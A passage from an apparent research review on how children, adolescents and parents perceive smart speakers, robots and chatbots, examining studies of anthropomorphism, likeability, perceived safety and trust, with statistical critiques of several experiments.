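Parents who rate devices without their children do not treat them all as mere machines either. In *Parental Responses to Aggressive Child Behavior towards Robots, Smart Speakers, and Tablets*, Naggita, Athiley and colleagues showed 332 American parents of 3- to 12-year-olds a video of a young woman playing an animal guessing game with a tablet, a smart speaker or a Nao robot. Each parent saw only one device. In half the videos, the woman lost her temper and cursed the device, shook it or slammed it down. Parents imagined that she was their child, then rated the device on two Godspeed scales and on the warmth, competence and discomfort scales of RoSAS.

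| Scale (range) | Tablet | Nao robot | Smart speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism (1–5) | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.80 |
| Animacy (1–5) | 2.68 | 2.98 | 3.14 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 2.74 | 3.52 | 3.57 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.24 | 5.40 | 5.68 |

The parents rated the smart speaker and the robot about the same, although Naggita and colleagues had expected the robot, with its head, arms and gestures, to score highest on all four of these scales. The parents rated both above the tablet on anthropomorphism, animacy and warmth, but only the speaker was reliably above it on competence. Discomfort ratings did not differ reliably between the three devices. All three could speak in these videos, so a voice alone doesn't explain the tablet's low scores. Perhaps the parents thought of a tablet as a screen for running programs and of a smart speaker as someone called Alexa.

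The parents' ratings resemble those of Flanagan's children in one respect: the children also thought that Alexa had about as much of a mind as Nao. But the children rated Nao higher on sensations and emotions, a difference that a single Godspeed score could easily hide. The two studies used different questions, so their scores cannot be compared to measure a gap between generations. They do suggest that a speaker does not need a human-like body for children or parents to see something human-like in it.

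Many parents also sympathised with the devices. Of those who watched the woman lose her temper, 72% said the device had been mistreated, against 12% of those who watched her give up calmly. Averaged over both kinds of video, parents felt more sympathy for the robot (4.04 out of 7) and the speaker (3.73) than for the tablet (3.07). Like the children who said it was wrong to hit Alexa, some parents may have been thinking of the cost of replacing the device. Parents worried mainly about the child's lack of patience or self-control.

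These parents were reacting to a short video in which an adult played their child. *Are Voice Assistants Becoming Family Members?*, by Horstmann, Strathmann and colleagues, surveyed 128 parents with a child and a voice assistant at home every six months for two and a half years. Parents who enjoyed the assistant, and who would be sad if it were gone, used it more. Parents' feelings of friendship towards it were rather weak and had no significant effect on how often they used it. Horstmann and colleagues conclude that parents appreciate the assistant as a useful and enjoyable tool but resist seeing it as a friend. Children seem less resistant, since most of the 6- to 10-year-olds in the study of familiar voice assistants described in the previous section said that theirs could be a friend.

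Parents and children may both feel sad at losing a device. The families in *The robot that stayed* still had Luka, a robot that had once read to their children. Lucas, aged nine, called it "kind of like my little brother", and said he knew it was a robot but would be sad if it were gone. A mother in another family called it "the closest thing we have to a pet". Twelve of the 19 families expressed affection or concern for the robot. Mascheroni's *A New Family Member or Just Another Digital Interface?* followed 20 families with young children and found that both parents and children attributed human-like or machine-like traits to smart speakers, and adjusted how they interacted with the speaker according to how it responded.

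Researchers can also compare the generations by how they talk to an agent, without asking anyone to choose a word or a number. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) compared how American adults and children spoke to Alexa and to a real person. Overall, the speakers tried harder to be clear with Alexa. People of both ages evidently expect a machine to misunderstand them, whatever they think about its feelings. The adults were not the children's parents, so the experiment does not measure agreement within families.

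Parents may also misjudge what their own children think. In the Digital Wellness Lab's survey of American parents, nearly half thought their child believed that the voice assistant had thoughts and emotions. Among the Scottish children who answered for themselves, 28% said that a smart speaker had feelings. The American children were as young as three and the Scottish ones at least eight, so age could explain the whole difference. But a parent who hears a child thank Alexa cannot tell whether the child thinks it has feelings or only that it might. Horstmann and colleagues' data on children have the same weakness, because parents answered for them.

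### The missing comparison with chatbots

Nearly all these agents predate chatbots that run on language models. Cozmo made noises, Roomba was silent, and the Alexa of 2022 mostly carried out short commands. Parents who found Alexa cold may have been thinking of its failures to answer their questions. A chatbot that remembers an argument they described last week and asks how it ended gives adults much more to anthropomorphise.

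No published study seems to have compared children's ratings of a chatbot with their own parents' ratings of it. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) may already have the data, because they collected parents' ratings but did not analyse them. In their experiment, adolescents and parents differed in which conversational style they preferred. The parents' ratings might show whether they found the chatbot as human-like as the adolescents did but liked it less, or found it less human-like.

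Newer work on younger children still leaves out the parents' view of the agent. In *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (2026), children answered eight yes/no questions about an AI called SmartBot and a human called Ms. Shelby. Seven closely match questions that Andries and Robertson asked about smart speakers, including whether the agent has feelings and can think for itself, so answers about SmartBot could be compared with answers about smart speakers. Parents reported only what technology the family had and how often the child used it.

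If researchers do ask parents about chatbots, the gap could be smaller than in the Alexa workshops, or even reversed in some families. For example, *AI moves into family life* (Axios, 2026) mentions a *New Yorker* profile of an Ohio mother and her two teenage daughters. The family used AI for purposes ranging from household logistics to emotional support, and the mother confided in it herself.

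## Do perceived intelligence, likeability and safety rise with human-likeness?

Kim, Xie and Yang provide the most direct evidence on whether young people like a chatbot better when it seems more human. They recruited 284 pairs of American parents and children online. The children were aged 11 to 15, and 94% had already used an AI chatbot. Everyone read two short conversations in random order and rated the chatbot after each, but Kim, Xie and Yang analysed only the children's ratings.

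### The best friend and the helper

In both conversations, a student complains to a chatbot that a project group ignored their ideas, and finally decides to try talking to the group again. The researchers used GPT-4.5 to write the conversations, which are 175 and 179 words long. One chatbot uses a relational style. It is warm, speaks as "I" and promises support, telling the student, "But I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The other uses a transparent style. It says that it is a machine without feelings and keeps an informational tone, replying, "While AI doesn't experience feelings, it knows being ignored can be upsetting".

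The adolescents gave these average ratings:

| Rating (1–5) | Relational | Transparent | Gap in standard deviations | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness | 4.03 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 0.025 |
| Likeability | 4.38 | 3.77 | 0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Emotional closeness | 3.62 | 2.83 | 0.61 | below 0.001 |
| Helpfulness | 4.29 | 3.88 | 0.38 | 0.082 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.64 | 0.28 | 0.015 |

P is the probability of a gap at least this large if style made no difference. The relational chatbot scored higher on everything, with the largest gaps in human-likeness, likeability and closeness. The transparent chatbot had just denied having feelings but still scored above the middle of the scale for human-likeness. One of the five items was about whether it communicated clearly, which may have raised its score.

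Kim, Xie and Yang conclude that the adolescents found the two styles similarly helpful, but their evidence is only that the gap in helpfulness was not statistically significant at the 5% level, which does not show that the styles were equal. The gap in helpfulness (0.41 points) was also larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which was significant. When the researchers reran their analyses seven times, each time adjusting for one more fact about the adolescents, such as how often they used ChatGPT, both gaps were significant in the same four analyses.

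These erratic results may have a technical cause. The main analyses adjusted for characteristics such as age. Unless the average age is first subtracted from each person's age, a standard analysis of this kind estimates the difference between the two styles for a child aged zero. That is far from 11, so the estimate is very imprecise. But the unadjusted average difference in helpfulness ratings is more than five times its standard error if an adolescent's two ratings correlate at about 0.35, as the supplementary tables suggest. The relational chatbot probably did seem more helpful, although both chatbots encouraged the student to talk to the group.

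Next, the researchers asked the adolescents which chatbot they would choose for themselves, and the parents which they would choose for their child.

| Choice | Adolescents | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Relational | 66.8% | 53.4% |
| Transparent | 13.8% | 28.8% |
| Both equally good | 19.4% | 17.8% |

These percentages leave out people who wanted neither chatbot or were not sure. With those people included, about 60% of the adolescents and 50% of the parents chose the relational chatbot. More adolescents (27) than parents (16) wanted neither.

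The wording of the answer options may explain some of the difference between the generations. The parents' options described the relational chatbot as a friendly "best-friend" and the transparent one as an honest "helper", while the adolescents' options had no descriptions. Calling one chatbot honest suggests that the other is less so, which could have pushed parents towards the transparent one. Kim, Xie and Yang do not report how often a parent and child from the same family made the same choice.

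### Who preferred the relational chatbot

The adolescents who preferred the relational style were worse off on several measures, scored on scales where the reference population has an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Their parents rated the quality of the child's family relationships at 46.6 on average, against 51.9 for adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot. The adolescents' own anxiety scores averaged 51.3 against 44.9, and their stress scores 55.8 against 51.6. Those who preferred the relational chatbot also had weaker friendships than those who liked both equally, by about four points. Isolation and depression did not differ reliably between the groups.

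This fits the theory that people who lack company are more drawn to human-like agents, but it is easy to overstate. An anxiety score of 51.3 is almost exactly average. The 35 or so adolescents who preferred the transparent chatbot were the unusual ones, because they were calmer than average. Two-thirds of the adolescents who made a choice preferred the relational style, so most of that group were probably not especially vulnerable. As Kim, Xie and Yang acknowledge, the study also can't show whether unhappiness makes the relational style attractive or whether something else, such as parenting, affects both.

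Boys rated the relational chatbot slightly higher than girls did on all five measures (correlations of 0.12 to 0.16), but boys and girls rated the transparent one about the same. Age made no reliable difference to how human-like either chatbot seemed.

The biggest limitation is that the adolescents read somebody else's conversation instead of chatting themselves. An adolescent may enjoy "I've got your back no matter what happens" once and find it tiresome the tenth time, or may become attached to a chatbot only after weeks of talking to it. The transcripts also differ in more than the chatbot's style. The student in the relational one says the day was "awful" and thanks the chatbot, while the student in the transparent one says the day "wasn't good" and never thanks it. Some of the relational chatbot's higher scores may come from seeing a student respond well to it.

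The study measured trust, closeness and helpfulness with a single item each, and it did not measure perceived intelligence or perceived safety. Most of the evidence on those two comes from adults.

### What adults' ratings show

*Understanding anthropomorphism in service provision* (Blut, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 108 samples with 11,053 people. It examined whether people who found a service robot more human-like also rated it higher in other ways. The researchers count chatbots and other AI as service robots, along with physical robots.

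Before averaging the correlations, they corrected each one for measurement error, because unreliable scales make a relationship look weaker than it is:

$$r_c = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\alpha_x\,\alpha_y}}$$

Here $r$ is the correlation in the original study, and $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are the reliabilities of the two scales, such as their Cronbach's alphas. If two scales with alphas of 0.85 and 0.80 correlate at 0.45, the corrected correlation is 0.55. The figures below are therefore somewhat higher than those in a typical study.

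| Rating | Average correlation with human-likeness | Variation in common |
|---|---|---|
| Animacy | 0.85 | 72% |
| Perceived intelligence | 0.54 | 29% |
| Likeability | 0.53 | 28% |
| Satisfaction | 0.41 | 17% |
| Intention to use | 0.35 | 12% |
| Usefulness | 0.32 | 10% |
| Perceived safety | 0.31 | 10% |
| Trust | 0.19 | 4% |

People who find an agent human-like also tend to find it clever and likeable and, to a lesser extent, feel safe with it. The link with trust is weak. Ratings of human-likeness and animacy are almost the same, which Blut and colleagues attribute to overlap between the two concepts. These findings are averages across studies, and 18 of the 29 relationships they tested varied between studies by more than chance would explain.

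These correlations cannot show that human-likeness causes the other impressions, because an agent that gives good answers may seem more human because it seems clever. Experiments that change the agent are better evidence. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021) combined 78 such studies, with about 6,000 participants, in a meta-analysis of human-like robot design. Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024), in *Talking body*, summarise the result as a medium-sized positive effect overall, including on trust, but Roesler et al. found no positive effect on perceived safety. So the adult evidence that human-like design helps is fairly good for general impressions and poor for safety.

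Likeability may also stop rising at some point. According to the roboticist Masahiro Mori's 1970 *uncanny valley* hypothesis, people like robots more as they become more human-like, until the robots are nearly human and suddenly seem creepy. *Human-Like Robots and the Uncanny Valley*, the meta-analysis based on Godspeed scores, supports the first half of this hypothesis, as people responded more positively to more human-like robots at low to medium levels of human-likeness. Robots that moved seemed more human-like than those that didn't, but were not necessarily more likeable.

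How human-like people want a robot to be also depends on its job. Blut and colleagues describe an experiment in which people preferred human-like robots for social roles and machine-like ones for investigative roles, such as lab assistant. Children may make a similar distinction, since they like to ask a voice assistant for quick facts but would rather ask a person why people help each other. If so, a human-like voice might make a bedtime storyteller more likeable but do little for a spelling checker.

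### Where the ratings come apart

Human-likeness does not seem to always raise the other ratings. In *ChatGPT on the Road* (Bond, Choe and colleagues, 2025), the ratings moved together only loosely when the agent changed. Forty adults drove in a simulator three times, once without an agent, once with a scripted agent and once with CARA, an agent that ran on GPT-4. Both agents had the same voice and made the same sympathetic remarks after events such as a dog running into the road, but only CARA could hold a conversation.

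| Godspeed scale (1–5) | Scripted agent | CARA |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 2.61 | 2.87 |
| Animacy | 2.62 | 3.07 |
| Likeability | 3.75 | 3.97 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| Perceived safety | 3.44 | 3.72 |

Only the difference in animacy was statistically significant (P = 0.023), and even that is doubtful, because a researcher who tests five scales at once would usually require a P value of 0.01 or less. But CARA scored 0.22 to 0.45 points higher on every scale. With 40 people, real differences of that size could easily miss the 5% limit, so the study doesn't show that conversation leaves likeability or perceived intelligence unchanged.

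The drivers also rated the agents on RoSAS, where CARA scored reliably higher on competence (5.03 against 4.29) but not on warmth. The difference in Godspeed intelligence was not reliable, although that scale is meant to measure much the same thing as RoSAS competence.

CARA failed to deal adequately with about 35% of the drivers' requests, partly because of speech recognition errors and a poor connection. Yet 25 of the 39 drivers whose answers counted liked it best, so they evidently did not judge it only by how often it succeeded. Bond and colleagues suggest that novelty may have helped, since none of the drivers had talked to ChatGPT while driving before.

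Participants in an experiment by Haresamudram and colleagues watched a video of someone interacting with either a speaker or a humanoid robot. The agent had one of four voices, some more human-sounding than others. Both the body and the voice affected how human-like the agent seemed, but neither had a significant effect on trust. The voice seemed to influence people's other impressions more than the body did. If that holds for children, a plain plastic toy with a lifelike voice might impress them more than a lifelike doll with a robotic voice.

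Adding a human-like cue can make an agent seem less human. Haresamudram and colleagues describe a study of banking chatbots in which users found a highly intelligent chatbot with no visible form more human-like than an equally intelligent one with a badly designed appearance. This may be because users imagined a better appearance than the one the designers created.

In children's and parents' ratings, too, perceived intelligence does not always rise with human-likeness. Older children in the monster game rarely thought the expressive Cozmo robot was cleverer than they were, and parents found a Nao robot more human-like than a tablet but not reliably more competent.

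Perceived intelligence probably depends more than likeability does on what the agent can do. A chatbot that answers a difficult question will seem clever whether or not it says "I". With language models, the effects of ability and human-likeness are hard to separate, because the same ability that makes their answers good also makes them sound human. A study that compares a modern chatbot with an old scripted one therefore varies both.

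### How one good impression can raise every score

The *halo effect* is the tendency for one good impression to influence unrelated judgements. A teacher who finds a pupil charming, for example, may mark the pupil's essay too generously. Similarly, when people rate a chatbot, a good impression of one quality can raise their ratings of others.

A simple model shows how much of the evidence this could explain. Suppose that a rating on scale $j$ combines the rater's general impression of the agent, $G$, with everything else that affects that scale, $U_j$:

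$$R_j = \lambda_j\,G + U_j$$

The coefficient $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the general impression affects rating $j$. If $G$ and all the ratings have a variance of 1, and the $U$ terms are unrelated to $G$ and to one another, the correlation between ratings $j$ and $k$ is $\lambda_j\lambda_k$. Two scales that each have a $\lambda$ of 0.73 will then correlate at 0.53, Blut and colleagues' figure for human-likeness and likeability, even if seeming human does nothing to make an agent likeable.

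With the same value for human-likeness, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.42 for safety and about 0.26 for trust. These lower values are plausible, because someone can enjoy an agent's company without feeling sure that it is right. Correlations between ratings from the same people therefore cannot rule out a halo, though the model doesn't prove that one is responsible.

Part of a halo might come from the rater rather than the agent, since some people give high marks to everything. Each adolescent rated two chatbots, which allows a rough check. In Kim, Xie and Yang's supplementary tables, different ratings of the same chatbot mostly correlate at 0.56 to 0.80, while ratings of one chatbot correlate with ratings of the other at only about 0.2 to 0.45. If generous marking were the whole explanation, the two sets of correlations would be about equal. Most of the correlation between ratings of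 the same chatbot must therefore come from what the adolescent thought of that chatbot.

The random order of the transcripts does not solve this problem either. The experiment is good evidence that the relational transcript raised the ratings, but it doesn't show how. The adolescents may have liked the relational chatbot because it seemed human. Or they may have liked it because it was kind ("Your ideas matter so much"), and then also rated it as realistic and lifelike because "fake" and "artificial" sound like criticisms. The relational chatbot said it was proud of the student, which is a much bigger compliment than the transparent one's description of the student's plan as "a thoughtful decision".

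An experiment with four chatbots could separate the effects of kindness and human-likeness. One would be kind and human-like, and another kind but openly mechanical ("This program has no feelings. Your idea was good, and here is a way to raise it again"). The other two would be unkind, one in a human way ("Honestly, I'd have ignored you too") and one in a mechanical way ("Idea quality: low"). If children liked the two kind chatbots about equally, designers could drop the pretence of feelings without making the chatbot less likeable. Kim, Xie and Yang suggest the more modest step of varying single features, such as the word "I" or a promise of support.

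### Feeling calm, feeling uneasy and being safe for a child

"Safety" can mean how calm the rater feels, whether the agent seems creepy, or whether a parent thinks a child should use it. A chatbot could do well on one of these and badly on another, so a single safety score is of little use.

Godspeed's perceived safety scale measures how calm people feel, and the evidence that human-likeness increases this is weak. Blut and colleagues' correlation of 0.31 is small enough that a modest halo effect could explain it, and Roesler and her co-authors found no benefit from human-like design. The drivers felt only slightly calmer with CARA than with the scripted agent, and the difference was not reliable. But they drove more steadily with CARA, drifting less within their lane and accelerating and braking more smoothly, which suggests that feeling safe and behaving safely can change by different amounts.

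Eeriness is more than a lack of calm, and Godspeed has no item for it. Diel, Weigelt and MacDorman (2021), in *A Meta-analysis of the Uncanny Valley's Independent and Dependent Variables*, found that the uncanny valley effect showed up strongly in ratings of eeriness and familiarity, and also in behaviour, such as how long people looked at something and whether they avoided it. Ho and MacDorman found eeriness almost independent of humanness, so an agent's human-likeness can rise without its eeriness rising, and vice versa.

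In ordinary use, adults don't seem to find talking agents especially creepy. The drivers reported about the same discomfort with CARA (2.12) as with the scripted agent (2.01). The parents who watched videos of the tablet, robot and speaker also reported similar discomfort with all three. Across Blut and colleagues' samples, human-likeness was not significantly related to negative feelings. But most of these agents were far from passing as human, and an average can hide a minority who strongly dislike them.

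Children's unease seems to depend less on nearly human faces than on what they think the agent knows or wants. Logan suspected that a soft toy was evil, and other children disliked the idea of a voice assistant that laughs, which suggests that an object can unsettle children when it seems to have an inner life it shouldn't have. A text chatbot could do that without a face. Researchers do not seem to have tested whether children's unease rises or falls as a chatbot becomes more human-like.

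A child's unease may be useful, since a child who finds it strange that a toy claims to miss them may be more careful about what they tell it. If a designer removes every creepy detail, children might like the toy more but also be less careful with it.

Parents also have to judge whether a child should talk to the agent at all. Kim, Xie and Yang come closest to measuring this, because they asked parents to choose between a transparent and a relational chatbot for their child. Parents who preferred the transparent one often stressed that children need reminding that AI has no real feelings. More than half of the parents with a definite answer still chose the relational one, especially when they imagined a young person who felt lonely, socially anxious or judged by others. Such adolescents may also be the most attracted to it, so these parents may be choosing a warm chatbot for the children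 the researchers most want to protect from depending on one.

Parents' preference for a chatbot doesn't show that they think it is safe, and reading 175 friendly words gives them little basis for judging its safety. The tone doesn't show whether the chatbot stores the conversation or what it would say in an emergency. Snapchat's My AI stayed friendly with its testers even when it missed signs of danger. Researchers could ask parents how safe each of two chatbots is for their child, then send both chatbots the same worrying messages and see whether the one parents thought safer responds better.

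## Does human-likeness raise trust?

Adolescents trusted the relational chatbot slightly more than the transparent one, but their single rating of trust doesn't show what they trusted it to do. A child might trust a chatbot to know the date of a battle but not to keep a secret. The first is trust in its competence, which psychologists often call cognitive trust, and the second is trust in its good will, or affective trust. Human-likeness could easily affect one more than the other.

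Researchers also have to choose between asking people how much they trust an agent and watching what they do when something is at stake.

| | Stated trust | Trust shown in a choice |
|---|---|---|
| In competence | Rating how accurate an answer is | Accepting the agent's answer instead of working it out |
| In good will | Agreeing that the agent acts in my best interest | Handing it points that it could keep |

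Most research measures trust only by what people say about it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* (Abramson, Sora-Cardenas and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025. Of these, 24 relied only on such statements, and 12 did not define trust.

### Experiments with adults

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 adults with an average age of 21 chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. For 58 of them, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show one of three levels of warmth and one of three levels of competence. For the other 57, they varied how well the chatbot seemed to understand the user's feelings and how much it seemed to share them. Each person tried nine versions and rated each from 1 to 7.

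| Change from the lowest to the highest level | Human-likeness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +1.31 | +0.60 |
| Competence | no reliable change | +2.31 |
| Understanding the user's feelings | +0.37 | +0.50 |
| Sharing the user's feelings | +0.49 | no reliable change |

Competence raised trust almost four times as much as warmth did, but did not make the chatbot seem more human. Most of the gain (1.97 points) came between the lowest and middle levels, so the result mainly shows that people distrust an incompetent chatbot. People who talked about relationships or their lifestyle found the chatbot more human-like than people who talked about biology or history did, but trusted it about the same.

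Some of the effect of warmth on trust probably comes from perceived competence, because people rated the warmest chatbots 0.40 points more competent than the coldest. When the researchers raised competence directly, trust rose by about 0.78 points for each point of perceived competence. At that rate, the extra 0.40 points would account for roughly 0.31 points of trust, or half of the effect of warmth, leaving only about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale for friendliness alone.

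A voice may have a clearer effect on trust. For *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), Michelle Cohn and colleagues gave 2,165 Americans aged 18 to 90 answers from a simulated language model, either as text or as text with speech. The model called itself either "I" or "the system". People who also heard the answers found the system more human-like and rated its information as more accurate. The word "I" raised accuracy ratings and lowered risk ratings in only one context. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 1,530 adults from four generations. According to Google Research, speech raised perceived accuracy in every generation, and "I" had no consistent effect.

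This is stated trust in competence, and the voice seems to have raised it without improving the answers. But a voice may not raise trust everywhere. Abramson and colleagues describe two small studies of health systems, averaging 18 participants, in which people trusted text more than speech because they found text easier to take in. In Haresamudram and colleagues' videos, changing how human the voice sounded did not significantly affect trust.

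In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested trust with a game in which a player hands over points, which usually grow, and depends on the other player to return a fair share. After chatting with GPT-4o about everyday subjects, 2,400 people in six countries decided how many of 100 points to entrust to it. Each person chatted with one of four versions. The most human-like version had a human emoji and a name such as Alex, wrote in a warm, informal style, asked friendly questions and varied its response speed. The least human-like version had a robot emoji and kept to the facts.

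People rated the most human-like version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale and sent it more messages, but in the game they entrusted it with almost the same number of points (a gap of 0.002 standard deviations). The sample was large enough to rule out an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust stayed flat because people found the human-like version no more competent. This doesn't quite fit the game, which depends more on the other player's fairness than on its competence.

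The results varied between countries. Human-like design raised stated trust in Brazil, while in Japan a version with a human-like design but a factual manner lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call these results exploratory. They estimated the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries, and about five of these 108 comparisons would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance.

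In another large experiment on financial advice, human-like cues didn't reliably change cognitive or affective trust either. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026), 1,256 adults asked a chatbot how to invest their savings. The chatbot had a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a code number, and a friendly or machine-like style. Each person saw one of the eight combinations. The friendly style raised perceived human-likeness the most, by 0.18 standard deviations, and the name had no effect on it.

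Yet people who found the chatbot more human-like also trusted it more, with correlations of 0.39 for cognitive trust and 0.59 for affective trust. Reani and colleagues conclude that the cues affect trust indirectly, by making the chatbot seem human. If so, the friendly style should have raised affective trust by about 0.18 × 0.59, or 0.11 standard deviations. With about 628 people on each side, the standard error is about 0.06, so the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting an effect that small. The result therefore doesn't refute their explanation, but it suggests that photos, names and friendly wording add little trust.

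Perceived human-likeness may also correlate with trust because people judge human-likeness partly by how well the chatbot works. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people what had made a chatbot seem human or not, they most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%) and whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%). A chatbot that understands the question is also more likely to answer it well.

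Abramson and colleagues' review found similarly mixed results across five studies of human-likeness, four of them experiments. In one experiment, a mismatch between an agent's voice and appearance did not affect trust, and in another, human-like explanations did no better than others. In the third, describing an adviser as human affected whether people took its advice only after the researchers allowed for how competent it seemed. In the fourth, warmth led to more trust than competence when a chatbot was human-like, but less when it was machine-like. The fifth study surveyed people who already used a voice assistant, and those who found it more human-like trusted its integrity more. As with Reani and colleagues' correlations, however, trusting the assistant might have made it seem more human.

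### A voice that tells people when to doubt it

People can trust an agent too much. *Trust calibration* means matching trust to the agent's reliability, so that a person accepts its advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, tested whether human-like cues help people calibrate their trust.

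In one experiment, 98 students looked at 96 ships through a simulated submarine periscope and identified each ship's type and heading. An assistant called SAM gave advice, which the students could accept or replace with their own answer. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, so it was right half the time overall. SAM appeared to some students as a humanoid robot and to others as a camera lens. It spoke in a monotone, with a random rise or fall in pitch, or with a pitch that indicated whether its advice was right. In the third case, its voice fell when the advice was right and rose, as if asking a question, on whichever part was wrong.

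Students found the humanoid picture more human-like than the lens, and both kinds of varied speech more human-like than the monotone. But the picture had no detectable effect on their stated trust, calibration or confidence in the advice they accepted. Meaningfully varied speech improved all three, while randomly varied speech, which sounded equally human, didn't.

Carter and colleagues conclude that a human-like feature helps when it lets people predict the agent's mistakes. The experiment supports this well, but SAM's tone was always correct, whereas a real chatbot can sound certain when it is wrong. Also, no group got the same information from a signal that wasn't human-like, such as a red or green light, so we can't tell whether a voice works better than a light.

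### Why comparing two agents side by side finds larger effects

Students who saw the humanoid picture trusted SAM about as much as those who saw the lens, even though the picture had done best in an earlier test of robot faces. Carter and colleagues had shown 50 online workers every possible pair of ten faces, asked which of the two looked "more competent and trustworthy", and used the face that won most often.

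The two tests differ in several ways, but one likely reason for their different results is that a comparison draws attention to the feature that differs. People who see one robot face have little idea whether it is unusually trustworthy, and they soon have SAM's mistakes to think about. People choosing between two faces can judge only by the faces, and they may also guess what the researcher is testing and answer accordingly.

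There is a statistical reason as well. People differ in how generously they mark, and this makes it harder to see a gap between two groups. When the same person rates both agents, much of that variation cancels out, so the gap is easier to detect. It can also look bigger in a published effect size. If $d$ is the gap in ordinary standard deviations and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two ratings, then dividing by the standard deviation of each person's differences gives

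$$d_{\text{diff}} = \frac{d}{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}$$

With a gap of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.8, this comes to 0.47, though people's ratings are exactly as far apart as before.

This may help explain why the adult experiments disagree. Kadambi and colleagues showed each person nine versions and found that warmth raised trust. Schimmelpfennig's and Reani's teams showed each person one version and found no overall effect. Comparing versions is closer to what a parent does when choosing between two toys in a shop. Ratings of a single agent are a better guide to how much a child will trust a toy they already own, because the child is not comparing it with another.

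### How children choose whom to believe

Young children can show whom they trust without using a rating scale. In the *selective trust* task, a child first watches two informants name familiar objects. One is consistently right and the other consistently wrong, perhaps calling a ball a shoe. The informants then give different names to an object the child has no name for, and the child chooses which informant to ask or which name to believe. A child who ignores the informants' records should pick the accurate one about half the time, so picking that informant more often shows that trust depends on past accuracy.

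*Shall I Trust You?* describes a study in which four-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, favoured the accurate informant on such a task. *Retrospective inferences in selective trust* cites evidence that from about four, children also prefer informants who are older, stronger, more familiar or nicer. A friendly robot might therefore earn some trust as a friendly adult does.

Li and Yow (2024) used a version of the task in which children heard one informant instead of choosing between two. Children aged 3 to 5 watched either a robot or a human adult name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly, and then heard the same informant name new ones. Children trusted an accurate robot about as much as an accurate human. After hearing mistakes, the younger children still trusted the human more than the robot, while the older ones treated the two alike.

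So the younger children trusted a human somewhat more than the human's accuracy justified. This may have been reasonable, since the adults they know are usually right about names, and one odd session is little evidence against that. A robot has no such reputation. The study doesn't show whether a more human-like robot would gain some of the same trust, because it compared a robot with a person.

*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which school-age children were more sceptical of inaccurate robots than adults were, and their scepticism increased with age. It also cites a finding that older children are less influenced by human-like features than younger ones but more willing to trust information from machines. Both findings fit the idea that children learn to trust machines for what the machines are good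 at.

The kind of human-like qualities a robot has also matters. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi (2025), in *The Minds That Matter*, showed children aged 6 to 9 pictures of identical Nao robots and described each one differently. The "Mind" robot could remember, make choices and work things out. The "Heart" robot could feel happy, sad or loving and knew what was nice and what was mean. The "Body" robot could feel hunger, pain and tiredness. A fourth robot could do none of these things.

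In the first study, 95 children rated how similar each robot was to "kids like you", from 0 to 3. The Mind, Heart and Body robots scored almost the same (1.96, 1.93 and 1.91), while a fourth robot without such abilities scored 0.39. Children also said they would rather learn from any of the first three than from the fourth. But in a second study with clearer descriptions, 96 children rated the Mind robot much smarter than the Heart robot (2.28 against 1.51) and wanted to learn from it more.

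Another 96 children then chose between the robots. Half heard two robots give different names to an unfamiliar object, such as "modi" and "toma", and said which robot they believed. The descriptions of the robots replaced the record of right and wrong answers used in the usual task. From about age seven and a half, children believed the Mind robot over the Heart robot more often than chance. The other half imagined giving toys, stickers or cookies to children who had none, and chose which robot's donation to copy, with no preference between Mind and Heart.

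For naming objects, then, the kind of mind a robot had mattered more than how human-like it was, since children had rated the two robots as about equally similar to themselves. Grigoreva Crean and Tasimi left the fourth robot out of the choice task, so they did not test whether having any human-like abilities makes children believe a robot more. The donation task is also hard to interpret because children did not know how much each robot had given, so they had little reason to prefer either.

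### Why young people say they trust a chatbot

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, surveyed 152 secondary-school students in Shanghai, with an average age of 16, who had all used AI chatbots, then interviewed 15 of the more experienced users. They expected trust to depend on students' knowledge of AI, sense of identity, social anxiety and resilience, but only resilience was reliably linked to it, accounting for about 3% of the variation in trust.

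In the interviews, students mostly said they trusted the chatbot because it was good at schoolwork. One objected to being asked whether the chatbot "tries its best" to help, because the phrase sounded too human, and preferred to talk about how effective it was. Another thought a chatbot that always agrees offers only short-lived comfort. Fourteen of the 15 students had received unsatisfactory answers, including invented references, but most kept using chatbots.

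Qiu and colleagues describe the students' trust as relatively high. The interviews support that for schoolwork, but the questionnaire doesn't. The average total for its 12 trust items, each scored from 1 to 5, was 36.2, almost exactly the midpoint of the possible range (12 to 60). The total combines items about competence with items about good will ("I believe that chatbots will act in my best interest"), so a student who trusts a chatbot's algebra but doubts its motives could get a middling score. The interviewees were experienced users who had volunteered, so they may also have been more trusting than their classmates.

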